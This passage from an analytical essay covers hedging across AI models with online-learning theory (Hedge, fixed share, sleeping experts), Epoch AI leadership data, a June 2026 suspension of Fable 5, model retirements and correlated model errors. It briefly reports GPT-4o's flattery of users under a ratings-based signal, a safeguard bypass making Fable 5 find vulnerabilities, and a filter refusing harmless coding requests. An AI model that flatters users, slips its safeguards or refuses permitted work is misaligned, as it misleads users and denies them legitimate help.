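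| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 157.9 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 161.3 | at least 54 |

Some of these changes may be noise. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by half a point, but Epoch's error ranges span several points. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, scored 161.0, too close to GPT-5.5 Pro's score to tell from the index which model is better.

The lead changes much less often if the experts are companies rather than models. From the release of o1 in December 2024 to mid-June 2026, Google DeepMind led for 16 days in spring 2025 and 23 days that autumn, and OpenAI led the rest of the time. A society that used OpenAI's latest model would nearly always have had the top-scoring one.

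The index also cannot show a former leader regaining the lead, because each model has only one score. The 17 changes are strong evidence that newcomers overtake leaders, but they don't show whether an older model would do better than the leader in new conditions.

### What a society gains by adopting newcomers

An appendix to *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* covers 18 models released between March 2024 and February 2026. It compares a user who adopted each new best model with one who stayed with the best model of 2024. By 2026, the first user's accuracy was 0.33 higher on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which good models already scored near the maximum, the gain was 0.01. These results come from a single historical sequence rather than an experiment. The paper describes its cost figures as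 more reliable, and they show that the lowest cost per correct answer fell about fourteenfold.

The same appendix has a simple model of why access to newcomers is valuable. Releases arrive at random times, and a newcomer's advantage over the current leader follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Users adopt a newcomer only if it is better, so the expected gain per release is

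μ Φ(μ/σ) + σ φ(μ/σ)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and φ its density. If newcomers are on average no better than the leader, the gain is still 0.40σ, because users can ignore the bad ones. Even if the typical newcomer is worse by a full σ, the gain is 0.08σ.

None of this gain comes from keeping weight on old models. Leaving 2.5% of decisions with the best model of 2024 would have lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro by about 0.008 by 2026, with no benefit. The useful hedge here is the ability to switch models. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reports that corporate IT teams are avoiding long commitments to any model so that they can change providers.

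Some users switch models within days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) studied 297 developers who used Fable 5 within three days of its release. Among their pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) from those three days that named a model, 82% named Fable 5. These developers were selected because they adopted it early, and the study's comparison group of 8,908 developers used Opus 4.8, an earlier Anthropic model, and never used Fable 5. Still, the premise that reliance changes slowly is doubtful for people who can switch models from a menu.

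### A newcomer needs a starting weight

Hedge and fixed share begin with a fixed list of d models. A model released in round 500 has no record and no weight, and multiplying its weight by any factor leaves it at zero.

A simple repair is to give each newcomer a weight w and reduce all existing weights by a factor of 1 − w. The proof for Hedge then carries over. In the n rounds after its arrival, and before anyone else arrives, society's loss exceeds the newcomer's by at most

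(1/η) ln(1/w) + ηn/8

Each arrival also adds up to (1/η) ln(1/(1 − w)) to society's regret against the older models. With η = 0.1 and w = 1%, the first term is 46 and the addition per arrival is 0.1. Seventeen newcomers would add at most 1.7, a small increase in exchange for being able to follow any of them. A thousand newcomers would add 100, so somebody has to choose which models to try, or the starting weights must be much smaller.

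*Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (Mourtada and Maillard, 2017) presents algorithms for this setting that don't need to know in advance when experts will arrive or how many there will be. Their time and memory use grows only in proportion to the number of experts present. Earlier work had treated newcomers as offshoots of existing experts, which would suit a new version from the same developer. Mourtada and Maillard drop that assumption, so their algorithms can also handle a model from an unknown company.

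But even with a starting weight, a newcomer gains influence slowly. With η = 0.1, a newcomer that starts at 1% and is better by 0.2 per round needs about 230 rounds to reach half of all decisions. If rounds are weekly, that takes more than four years, while a leading model keeps its lead for only about seven weeks. Societies that want to keep up with newcomers have to judge them mainly by tests, before they have a long record of real decisions.

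### Rankings often survive a change in conditions

In the pension example, model B was worse than model A for ten years and then became better, although neither model changed. This is rarer than a new model taking the lead, and it is the only event that directly rewards keeping weight on a model with a worse record.

The best-known evidence suggests that such reversals are unusual. *Accuracy on the Line* (John Miller, Rohan Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many image models on familiar test data and on data from changed conditions, such as satellite images from later years. Accuracy usually fell on the new data, but when the two accuracies were suitably rescaled and plotted against each other, the models lay close to a straight line, so a model that was better on the familiar data was usually better on the new data too.

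Their paper also reported a weaker relationship for some artificial image distortions and for detecting tumours in tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data. In 2022, Damien Teney and colleagues found real datasets on which models that did better on familiar data did worse on new data. They argued that earlier studies could miss such cases because of how they selected their models. A model can gain accuracy by relying on a pattern that holds only in the old data, and it then loses the most accuracy when the pattern breaks. Pension model A relied on one such pattern, in which bonds rose whenever shares fell.

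The evidence on current language models is more limited. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* tested 11 models twice on the same graduate-level science questions, first as multiple choice and then without the answer options. The best accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.77 and the average from 0.66 to 0.51, so the best model's advantage over the average stayed at about 0.25. This is consistent with stable rankings, but a different model may have been best each time.

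First place in the ranking is less stable. Among 15 models in the same paper, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 did best on a mix of easier tests, while its cheaper Sonnet 4.6 did best on MMLU-Pro, with 85% correct. Sonnet's result comes from 200 questions and has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so luck may explain the switch.

Moving from benchmarks to real work also changes the conditions. Hua examined six upgrades in which the new model scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark. The share of developers' pull requests merged within a week did not rise significantly after any of the upgrades, and five of the six estimates were slightly negative. The new models' lead seems to disappear in real work rather than reverse. However, the merge rate is a weak test of quality, because about 95% of requests were merged even before the upgrades, and in a sample from the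 same study, 95% of merges were made by the developer who wrote the request.

Reversals between close competitors are therefore probably common, but they do little harm, because a society that uses the wrong one of two similar models loses only a little on each decision. A reversal between models that were far apart would do a lot of harm, and the image studies suggest this happens mainly when the leading model relied on a pattern that stops holding.

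In the earlier two-model example, fixed share with a share rate of 0.001 loses about 9 more than Hedge over 2,000 rounds if the ranking never reverses, and about 154 less if it reverses halfway. A minimum weight therefore lowers expected loss if the chance of such a reversal is above roughly 6%, before counting the expense of keeping B in operation. This threshold is low, but it would be higher with smaller gaps between the models or fewer rounds after the reversal. Nobody has good estimates of the probability of a reversal for language models.

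### The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A leading model can also become unavailable while it is still performing well. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the company received a US government directive barring all foreign nationals from both models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced that it would disable both models for every customer and that its other models were unaffected. It later explained that it could not reliably check nationality in real time. In *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, Stanciuc (2026) writes that the order was, by several accounts, the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

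The security dispute was over a way Amazon researchers had found around Fable 5's safeguards, which led the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic considered the finding minor and said that other public models could do the same. In *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, Wheatley (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, instead emphasized that the government had first asked Anthropic's chief executive to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and that the chief executive had declined. On either account, nobody could have predicted the shutdown from a record of how well the model served its users.

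According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

Most Fable 5 users had an obvious alternative. The Next Web reported that developers went back to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's earlier Opus models. Among the 297 developers in Hua's study, Fable 5's share of pull requests fell from 82% to 0.9% during the suspension, when Opus 4.8's share was 75%. The developers kept working at about the same pace, opening 4.8 pull requests a day each before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. The merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 4.3.

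The small effect is unsurprising. Opus 4.8 was two weeks old when the suspension began and scored 158.3 on Epoch AI's index, 2.7 points below Fable 5. Epoch estimates that frontier scores rise by 14 points a year, so losing Fable 5 set its users back by about ten weeks.

Other users had worse alternatives. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so its partners had no equal substitute until access returned. Gartner, a technology advisory firm, told clients to choose a replacement for each task themselves instead of accepting Anthropic's default, and to pause work for which lower quality was unacceptable.

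The June case was an easy test. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so no competitor had closed for lack of customers and no user had forgotten how to work with the alternatives. The replacement came from the same company and ran in the same tool. A directive against everything Anthropic sold, or one that arrived after ten years of near-universal reliance on one model, would have been harder to absorb.

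Having several suppliers may also protect less than it seems to. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI was also asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A country that used Anthropic's models and kept OpenAI's as a reserve would have depended on one government for both. Models that users can download and run themselves are harder to withdraw. The best of these in Epoch's scores up to mid-June was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, at 152.7. That is 8.6 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, or about seven months of progress at the recent pace.

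Many users did not go back to Fable 5 when it returned. In the first two weeks of July, only 27% of the same developers' pull requests named it. The model's three-day record from June was a poor guide to the product that came back, which had a new safety filter that blocked more harmless coding requests and passed them to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* also describes complaints about weaker performance and about limits on how much subscribers could use the model.

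### Routine retirements catch most users unprepared

Developers often withdraw models, usually with notice. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for code changes that moved software away from retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. An estimated 82% came after the shutdown date. Only 27% of these late changes came within a month of the shutdown, and 55% within three months. The study's coders classed 40% of the late changes as repairs and 45% as planned changes that mentioned no failure, so a late change did not always mean a broken product.

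Few developers had a second model ready. In 94% of cases, the model's name was written directly into the source code, and only about 3% of the changes were in software that already had a layer for directing requests to different models. Even those projects were late about as often as the others. Of the developers who moved, 8% switched to another provider and 16% added a second provider. Projects that had been through an earlier retirement were just as likely to be late the next time.

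Longer notice helped more. After 60 to 76 days' notice for three older Claude models, between 86% and 98% of changes came too late. About 14% did when OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, a service for building AI assistants. The comparison is imperfect because leaving that service meant rewriting code, which may have encouraged users to plan. Still, a rule requiring long notice could protect users from ordinary retirements without sending decisions to a worse model. It would not have helped in June, when the directive took effect immediately.

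Retirements also make it harder to maintain a minimum weight, because they mostly remove older models, which such a rule is supposed to keep in use. After Anthropic shut down Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, no customer could give it even 0.1% of decisions through the company's service, however useful it might have become.

### Sleeping experts

Online learning has a formal setting for models that are sometimes unavailable. Jun, Orabona and Wright (2017), in *Online Learning for Changing Environments using Coin Betting*, define it with a variable that is 1 when an expert is awake, meaning that it gives advice in that round, and 0 when it sleeps. A sleeping expert must have zero weight. Regret against it counts only the rounds in which it was awake:

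regret against model i = sum of (society's loss − loss of i) over the rounds in which i is awake

The aim is for this to grow no faster than roughly the square root of the number of those rounds. The definition covers unreleased models, which are asleep until their release, and retired models, which stay asleep permanently.

A common method keeps a sleeping model's weight and divides its decisions among the others in proportion to their weights. Suppose A has 95% of decisions, B 4% and C 1%. If A becomes unavailable, B immediately gets 80% and C 20%. Unlike Fable 5, A gets its old 95% back when it returns.

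This makes withdrawal very different from a reversal. In the two-model example, Hedge had reduced B's weight to about two in a billion and needed another 1,000 rounds to recover after a reversal. If A is withdrawn instead, B is the only model left and gets every decision in the next round. Nobody has to learn from bad results that A has gone, so plain Hedge adapts as quickly as fixed share, and a minimum weight doesn't speed up adaptation in this calculation.

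The calculation assumes that B can take over everyone's decisions overnight. In practice, a company that served only two customers in a billion would have closed, and one that served 2% may lack the computers to serve the other 98%. Weight on B can help indirectly by keeping its company in business, but paying the company to hold spare capacity would address the problem more directly.

Regret against sleeping experts also leaves out the harm caused by a model's absence. If A would have had a loss of 0.2 per round and B has 0.4, then 19 rounds without A add 3.8 to society's loss, but none of it counts as regret because A was asleep. When B is the only alternative, improving B would reduce that loss, but changing the weights would not.

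A model can also be available to some people and not to others, which was the aim of the June directive. *Online Minimax Multiobjective Optimization* (Lee, Noarov and colleagues, 2022) covers sleeping experts together with guarantees that hold separately for each group of people, including groups that overlap. Under such a guarantee, citizens could keep using the leading model while foreign nationals got results close to those of the best model still open to them. That was impossible in practice in June because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart.

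## What misspecification means, and which kinds a minimum weight covers

When Anthropic shut off Fable 5, nothing was wrong with the model's record. Misspecification is a different problem: the leading model is available, but people have misjudged it. It can arise in three ways:

- *Wrong assumptions*: the leader's assumptions about the world are false, and another model's are better. Pension model A, which counted on bonds to rise whenever shares fell, is an example.
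- *Wrong measure*: the losses people record are not the losses they care about, so weight moves to the model that does best on the measure.
- *Shared failure*: every model in the pool does badly.

A minimum weight protects well against wrong assumptions, slightly limits the damage from a wrong measure, and does almost nothing about failures the models share.

### Wrong assumptions

Bayes' rule eventually favours the true model if the pool contains one. If it doesn't, Bayes' rule can give one of the false models a very high probability for no good reason, even with plenty of data. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, consider a fair coin and two models, one of which gives heads a 40% chance and the other 60%. The models are equally wrong, so their probabilities ought to stay near one half. Yet after 1,000 tosses, one of them has a probability above 99% in about 73% of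 datasets.

Which model the odds favour depends on luck. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% model by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. In 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 32, which gives odds of roughly 370,000 to 1 for whichever model is ahead.

If one of two wrong models is slightly less wrong, it eventually gets nearly all the probability, but this can take many observations. For example, if two models put the chance of heads at 42% and 60% for a fair coin, the worse one (60%) still gets more than 99% of the probability in 14.8% of datasets of 1,000 tosses. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents the same tendency in prominent applications in macroeconomics and neuroscience, where nearly all the probability went to one model although other measures of fit showed no large differences.

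A minimum weight limits the harm from such confidence. Suppose the 60% model has gained a typical lead by luck over 1,000 fair tosses, and the coin then changes so that it lands heads 40% of the time. Under Bayes' rule, the 40% model starts with a weight of about three in a million and needs about 158 tosses on average to reach equal weight. After 100,000 fair tosses, the typical lead is ten times as large on the logarithmic scale, and the 40% model needs about 1,580 tosses. With a minimum weight of 0.05%, it needs at most about 94 tosses on average in either case.

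More data helps when there are two models, but Grünwald and Langford proved in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* that it may not help when there are infinitely many. In their construction, one good classifier is wrong in, say, 20% of cases, and all the others are wrong in nearly 36%. The bad classifiers are always right on easy cases and guess at random on hard ones. In a long enough list, one of them will have guessed right on every hard case so far. Its perfect record gives it far more probability than the good classifier, but it still gets nearly 36% of new cases wrong. When it guesses wrong, another bad classifier with a perfect record takes its place, and this continues however much data arrives.

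Hedge's regret bound rules this out even if no model is true, because the bound holds for any sequence of losses. Suppose Hedge uses classification errors as its losses, and the good classifier starts with a weight of 1%. With a suitable learning rate, Hedge then makes at most about 152 more errors on average than the good classifier over 10,000 cases, so its error rate is at most about 1.5 percentage points higher.

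Bayes' rule is itself a version of Hedge, with a learning rate of 1 and logarithmic loss, but its guarantee covers only that loss, and good results on it need not carry over to the loss people care about. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) simulated data in which about half the points scattered around zero and the rest were exactly zero. Predicting zero everywhere was best, but the models wrongly assumed equal noise everywhere, and Bayes' rule favoured needlessly complicated ones. Up to about 100 data points, its forecasts had a lower total logarithmic loss than the best single model, but about three times that model's squared error. In a similar experiment, lowering the learning rate to about 0.4 gave much better predictions. Grünwald and van Ommen say that further study is needed to learn whether this also happens with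 real data.

If a society choosing among five models doubts that any of them is true, it should respond to their records less sharply than Bayes' rule would. It does not face an infinite list of lucky classifiers.

Such caution slows learning. *Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) studies someone who must decide between two possibilities without knowing how reliable the evidence is. After one signal that could be anywhere from useless to perfectly accurate, the belief that minimises worst-case regret puts 75% on the possibility the signal favours. Given many signals of the same fixed quality, this cautious learner still finds the truth, but their error after n signals shrinks like e^(−C√n), while the error of someone who knows the quality shrinks exponentially in n.

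### Wrong measure

Suppose society scores models by user ratings, and model A flatters its users:

| Model | Loss according to ratings | Real loss | Long-run weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 97.5% |
| B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.5% |

Society sets its weights by fixed share with the earlier settings, η = 0.1 and α = 0.001, and its real loss settles at 0.495 per round. With plain Hedge the loss would approach 0.5, so the minimum weight avoids only 0.005 of the 0.2 that society loses by preferring A to B. A society that ignored the ratings and split its decisions equally would lose 0.4, so learning from the ratings made things worse, even though regret measured by the ratings is close to zero.

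More rounds of ratings do not help, because each one favours A again. The minimum weight becomes useful only if someone corrects the measure. Society then moves to B, as in the earlier two-model example, and moves much faster with fixed share than with Hedge. Having some users on B may also make the error easier to notice, since their real results can be compared with those of A's users.

OpenAI made a mistake of this kind in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulses. OpenAI later said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. The company's tests looked good, and the users who tried the update before its full release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but OpenAI released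 the update anyway and began to withdraw it three days later, after public complaints. The reversal was easy because the earlier version was ready, but the ratings alone would not have prompted it.

Earlier that month, Meta had entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. This version, which Meta had tuned for conversation, took second place. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

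Even honest votes can produce a misleading ranking. LMArena fits the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a single number for its strength. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI model that beats every other in direct comparisons may not rank first, and that adding a copy of one model can change how the others rank.

### Shared failure

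Regret compares society only with the models in its pool. Suppose all five pension advisers have a loss of 0.8 in every round, while an ordinary savings account would have had a loss of 0.3. Whatever weights society uses, its loss is 0.8 and its regret is zero, so fixed share's guarantee holds but gives no protection.

Bayesian comparisons have the same limitation. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* gives the example of a test that succeeds every time. One hypothesis says the chance of success is some fixed number, and the other says it is lower, with all lower values equally likely. After n successes, the evidence favours the first hypothesis by n + 1 to 1, whatever the number is. If the number is 1%, the first hypothesis is absurd after 99 successes in a row, but the evidence still favours it by 100 to 1 because the alternative is even worse.

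Combining models can help if they are wrong in opposite directions. In the coin example, the average of 40% and 60% is exactly the true 50%. If the models said 60% and 70%, no weights could bring the forecast down to 50%. Even when the errors are opposite, the weights must be nearly equal to get close to 50%. Giving 2.5% of the weight to the model that says 40% lowers the combined forecast only from 60% to 59.5%. Lowering the learning rate η from 1 to 0.1 helps more. A typical run of 1,000 tosses then leaves the weights at about 78% and 22%, and the combined forecast avoids roughly two thirds of the extra logarithmic loss that comes from relying on one model.

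Otherwise, society has to look outside the pool, for example by adding the savings account as a sixth expert. Society could then switch to something that works, and its regret would show how badly the advisers were doing. A larger pool helps only if the additions fail on different cases, and finding out how often current models fail together requires measurement.

### Would a cautious planner rely on one belief?

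*Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) studies a planner who wants to maximise the welfare of people who disagree about how the world works. The planner worries that their beliefs are misspecified, but instead of averaging them, ends up adopting one person's belief and ignoring everyone else's. This result seems to undermine the whole case for hedging.

The planner judges each policy by imagining an adversary who picks the probabilities. The adversary may depart from the beliefs the planner considers plausible, but pays a penalty for doing so:

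value of a policy = the minimum over probabilities p of [expected welfare under p + λ × (distance from p to the nearest plausible belief)]

The distance is relative entropy, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A smaller λ means more fear of misspecification. The planner may choose any set of plausible beliefs made up of people's own beliefs and averages of them. Mudekereza assumes the planner chooses the set under which the best policy has the highest value.

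In the proof, the planner keeps a single belief because each additional one gives the adversary more options, which can never raise the value. The value of a policy is convex in that belief, so an average of two beliefs never gives a higher value than the better of the two. The planner therefore picks an individual's belief.

Suppose an investment pays 1 if the economy does well and 0 if it does badly, while a safe option always pays 0.5. One person puts the chance of a good economy at 80%, another at 30%. With λ = 1, the investment is worth about 0.70 to a planner who adopts the first belief. Under the second belief, or under the average of 55%, the planner prefers the safe option, which is worth 0.5. The planner therefore adopts the 80% belief because it gives the best available policy the highest value, without using any evidence about the economy. The planner would make the same choice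 with no fear of misspecification.

That rule for choosing beliefs is the assumption most open to objection. Someone worried about wrong beliefs has little reason to prefer the most encouraging one. Mudekereza also considers a planner who must account for every belief and every average of them. The averages then make no difference, because the worst case is always some individual's belief. But this planner guards against everyone's belief, which is very different from following one person.

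The main result also concerns a choice without feedback. Suppose the economy actually does well 30% of the time. A planner who holds the 80% belief and invests in every round earns 0.3 on average instead of 0.5. After enough rounds the difference is obvious, and Hedge would move weight to the safe option. The theorem does not justify ignoring those losses. It is more relevant to one-time decisions, where results arrive too late to correct the belief.

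Finally, a society can hold one belief without giving all decisions to one model. Mudekereza shows that averaging beliefs becomes possible again under a different rule for respecting agreement, provided that people want different things and some of them share at least one plausible belief. In an application to medical treatment, averaging can lead a planner to divide people between two treatments. The old treatment always yields a welfare of 2, and the new one yields 1 or 4, depending on which of two experts is right. If the planner trusts both experts equally and λ = 1, the condition for the best policy implies giving the new treatment to about 23% of people. A planner who believed only one expert would give everyone the same treatment.

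Mudekereza's result is therefore a good reason not to assume that averaging beliefs is always the cautious choice, but it doesn't show that a society should rely on one model if it observes losses and can change its weights.

### When no model is everyone's favourite

Another argument for using several models does not depend on any future change. Suppose a third of people rank three models 1, 2, 3, another third rank them 2, 3, 1, and the rest rank them 3, 1, 2. Two thirds prefer model 1 to model 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever model society picks, most people would prefer the same alternative.

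A *maximal lottery* solves this by choosing a model at random, using probabilities that win at least half of the comparisons on average against any model. In the example, each model has a probability of one third. If the majorities differ in size, each model's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If one model beats all the others, the lottery always chooses it.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under idealised assumptions about voters, such a circle becomes almost certain as the number of options grows. With three options, only about 6% of the possible distributions of preferences produce one. The evidence on actual models depends on the criteria. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures such as accuracy, speed and answer length as voters, and finds circles in 51 of the 57 subjects of the MMLU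 test. That search counted a subject if any three of six measures produced a circle, which makes circles easy to find. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) compares four models under 45 scoring rules and finds no circles, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 beating each of the other three.

LMArena's votes also have a clear winner when Khalaf and colleagues combine them using the maximal lottery, which gives Gemini 2.5 Pro 100%. But people who write in different languages prefer different models, and the combined result can depend heavily on how many people from each group vote. In an invented example in the same paper, English speakers prefer model 1 to both others, while Spanish speakers' preferences form a cycle. If 40% of the votes are English, models 1 and 3 get about 45% each, but if 55% are English, model 1 gets 100%.

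Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose a *robust lottery*, which maximises the win rate in whichever group does worst. An earlier version of the paper, by Khalaf, Calmon and colleagues, gives the resulting weights across four language groups:

| Model | Weight |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 29.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, experimental version | 27.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% |

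On votes held out for testing, the robust approach raised the win rate of the worst-served groups and modestly lowered that of the best-served ones. If society knows which language someone uses, it can do better by giving each language group the model it prefers. A lottery makes more sense when everyone has to use the same system, or when nobody can observe the differences that matter.

These lotteries would not keep pension model B in use during A's good decade. A model that does worse than another against every opponent in every group gets no weight in a robust lottery, however useful it might become later. A minimum weight keeps such models in use, but it is easier to exploit. Fixed share gives every model the same minimum, so a company could nearly double its guaranteed share by entering a copy of its model. In a maximal lottery, the model and its copy would split the weight the model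 had alone.

A lottery also does not correct a wrong measure. More than a quarter of the robust lottery's weight goes to the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation. That version may have served some language groups better, but we cannot tell from votes alone whether a model is more useful or just better at winning votes.

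## Whether minority models fail on different questions

Only measurement can show whether model B does well when model A does badly. Researchers mostly use three measures of how much models' mistakes overlap:

- *Error correlation* (ρ): mark each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and correlate two models' marks over many questions. At 0, knowing that one model is wrong does not help to predict whether the other is. At 1, both are wrong on exactly the same questions.
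- *Agreement when both are wrong*: of the questions that two models both get wrong, the share on which they give the same wrong answer.
- *Co-failure rate* (β): the share of questions on which every model in the pool is wrong.

When every model is wrong, a society that chooses among their answers will be wrong too, so its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β, where β is the co-failure rate. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* applies this ceiling to votes, to routers, which send each question to one model, and to cascades, in which a cheap model answers first and a stronger one takes over when the first model's confidence is low. The ceiling also applies to a society that splits its decisions among models by weight, but not to averages of numerical forecasts, since an average can be right when every forecast in it is off.

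Using other models can therefore improve on the leader's accuracy by at most the leader's error rate minus β. If A is wrong on 16% of questions and all five models are wrong on the same 5%, always choosing the best model for each question would raise accuracy by 11 percentage points.

### Pairwise correlations do not determine β

It would be convenient to estimate β from error correlations, which require comparing only two models at a time. The same paper proves that this cannot work, using pools of three models. The table shows one way to arrange their mistakes:

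| Questions | Wrong in pool 1 | Wrong in pool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | none | A, B and C |
| Second quarter | A and B | A |
| Third quarter | A and C | B |
| Last quarter | B and C | C |

In both pools, each model is wrong half the time and each pair is wrong together a quarter of the time, as two independent models would be, so every error correlation is zero. But β, the share of questions that every model gets wrong, is zero in pool 1 and one quarter in pool 2. When A is wrong, some other model is always right in pool 1, but in pool 2 all the others are wrong too half the time. A society therefore cannot tell from the correlations alone how much its hedge would help.

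The right answer can still be hard to find when β is low. A majority vote is right on only a quarter of the questions in pool 1, because two of the three models are wrong on each of the other questions. In pool 2, it is right on three quarters.

### Better models make more similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from 71 models on a leaderboard called Helm and 349 on one run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On Helm, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models could agree more often than random picking predicts just because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Still,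 one pair of models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

More accurate models agreed more often on the questions they both got wrong. In the paper's regression for Helm, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average give the same wrong answer to about 74% of those questions. Having the same developer adds only 2 percentage points. If this pattern continues, models will become worse hedges for one another as developers improve them.

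Shared mistakes can also hide the leader's failures. Households that compare A's pension advice with B's get no warning if both give the same bad advice. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) examined 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models and found that even a model's agreement with itself is weak evidence that its answer is right. When the largest model gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts at a question from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. In an exploratory check, smaller GPT and Claude models gave matching wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

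Choosing a minority model from another developer helps less than one might expect. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, then

share of questions both get wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is ρ = 0.36, they both accept 4.2% of false claims, and if it is ρ = 0.26, they both accept 3.3%. But if the less correlated partner accepts 15% of false claims instead of 10%, the joint figure rises to 4.3%, which cancels the benefit of the lower correlation. Minority models have worse records by definition, so hedges that rely on them will often have this problem.

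*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found much the same in 15 models with downloadable weights. It used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different type of probe, that share rose slightly.

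### How often every model fails

In June 2026, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* reported β for pools of up to 67 models from 21 developers:

| Test | Models | Questions every model got wrong | β | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 67 | 17 of 330 | 0.052 | 0.030–0.081 |
| MATH-Hard, harder problems of the same type | 67 | 13 of 298 | 0.044 | 0.023–0.073 |
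| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 0.079 | 0.026–0.176 |
| GPQA, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0 | up to 0.03 |
| GPQA, free response | 18 | 10 of 79 | 0.127 | 0.062–0.220 |

Guessing probably explains much of the contrast between the last two rows. If 18 models picked at random among four options, all of them would be wrong on only 0.6% of questions. With 52 models, the share would be less than one in a million. A lucky guess doesn't help a household that needs advice, so the free-response figure is a better guide to most uses of AI. However, that figure depends on the grading. Five AI judges marked the answers by majority vote. β would have been 0.241 if a correct mark had required all five to agree, and 0.038 if one had been enough.

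On MATH-500, the paper also estimated what β would be if pairwise correlations captured all the dependence between models. It fitted a standard statistical model, the Gaussian copula, to every pair of models and got 0.023, less than half of the observed 0.052. A simpler version of the method gave accurate predictions for pools of two models and steadily worse ones as the pool grew.

The likely reason is that some questions defeat every model. Suppose this is true of a share π of questions, and each of d models independently gets a share a of the others wrong. Then

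β = π + (1 − π) × a^d

If every model fails the same 5% of questions (π) and each independently fails 30% of the rest (a), the share that all of them fail (β) is 13.6% with two models, 5.2% with five and 5.0% with 67. The first few models provide nearly all the protection. After that, only a model that can answer some of the shared 5% would reduce β much.

The results are fairly encouraging for the premise that some minority model does well when the leader does badly. The best model was wrong on 16.4% of the MATH-500 problems, and at least one of the other 66 models was right on about two thirds of those. For just over half of the programming problems the best model failed, another model was right. But fixed share moves weight between whole models and can't choose a different one for each problem, so after a shift it could gain only as much as the best single replacement.

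These estimates rest on very few questions, and a mistake in the answer key would look like every model failing. For the programming test, the paper kept only problems whose published solution passed its own grader, to reduce this risk. The paper also left out dedicated reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so β on these mathematics problems is probably lower for the best models now in use.

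### Finding the model that is right

In stable times, it is hard to benefit from another model being right when the best model is wrong. On a mix of easier tests, the best of 15 models answered 92.3% of questions correctly, and a router that always picked a correct model when there was one would have reached 96.7%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* trained three routers to predict from a question's text which model to use. One achieved 9% of the possible gain, with an interval that included zero, and the other two did worse than always using the best model. A fourth router, GPT-5-mini with a description of each model's strengths, sent every question to the best model and so gained nothing.

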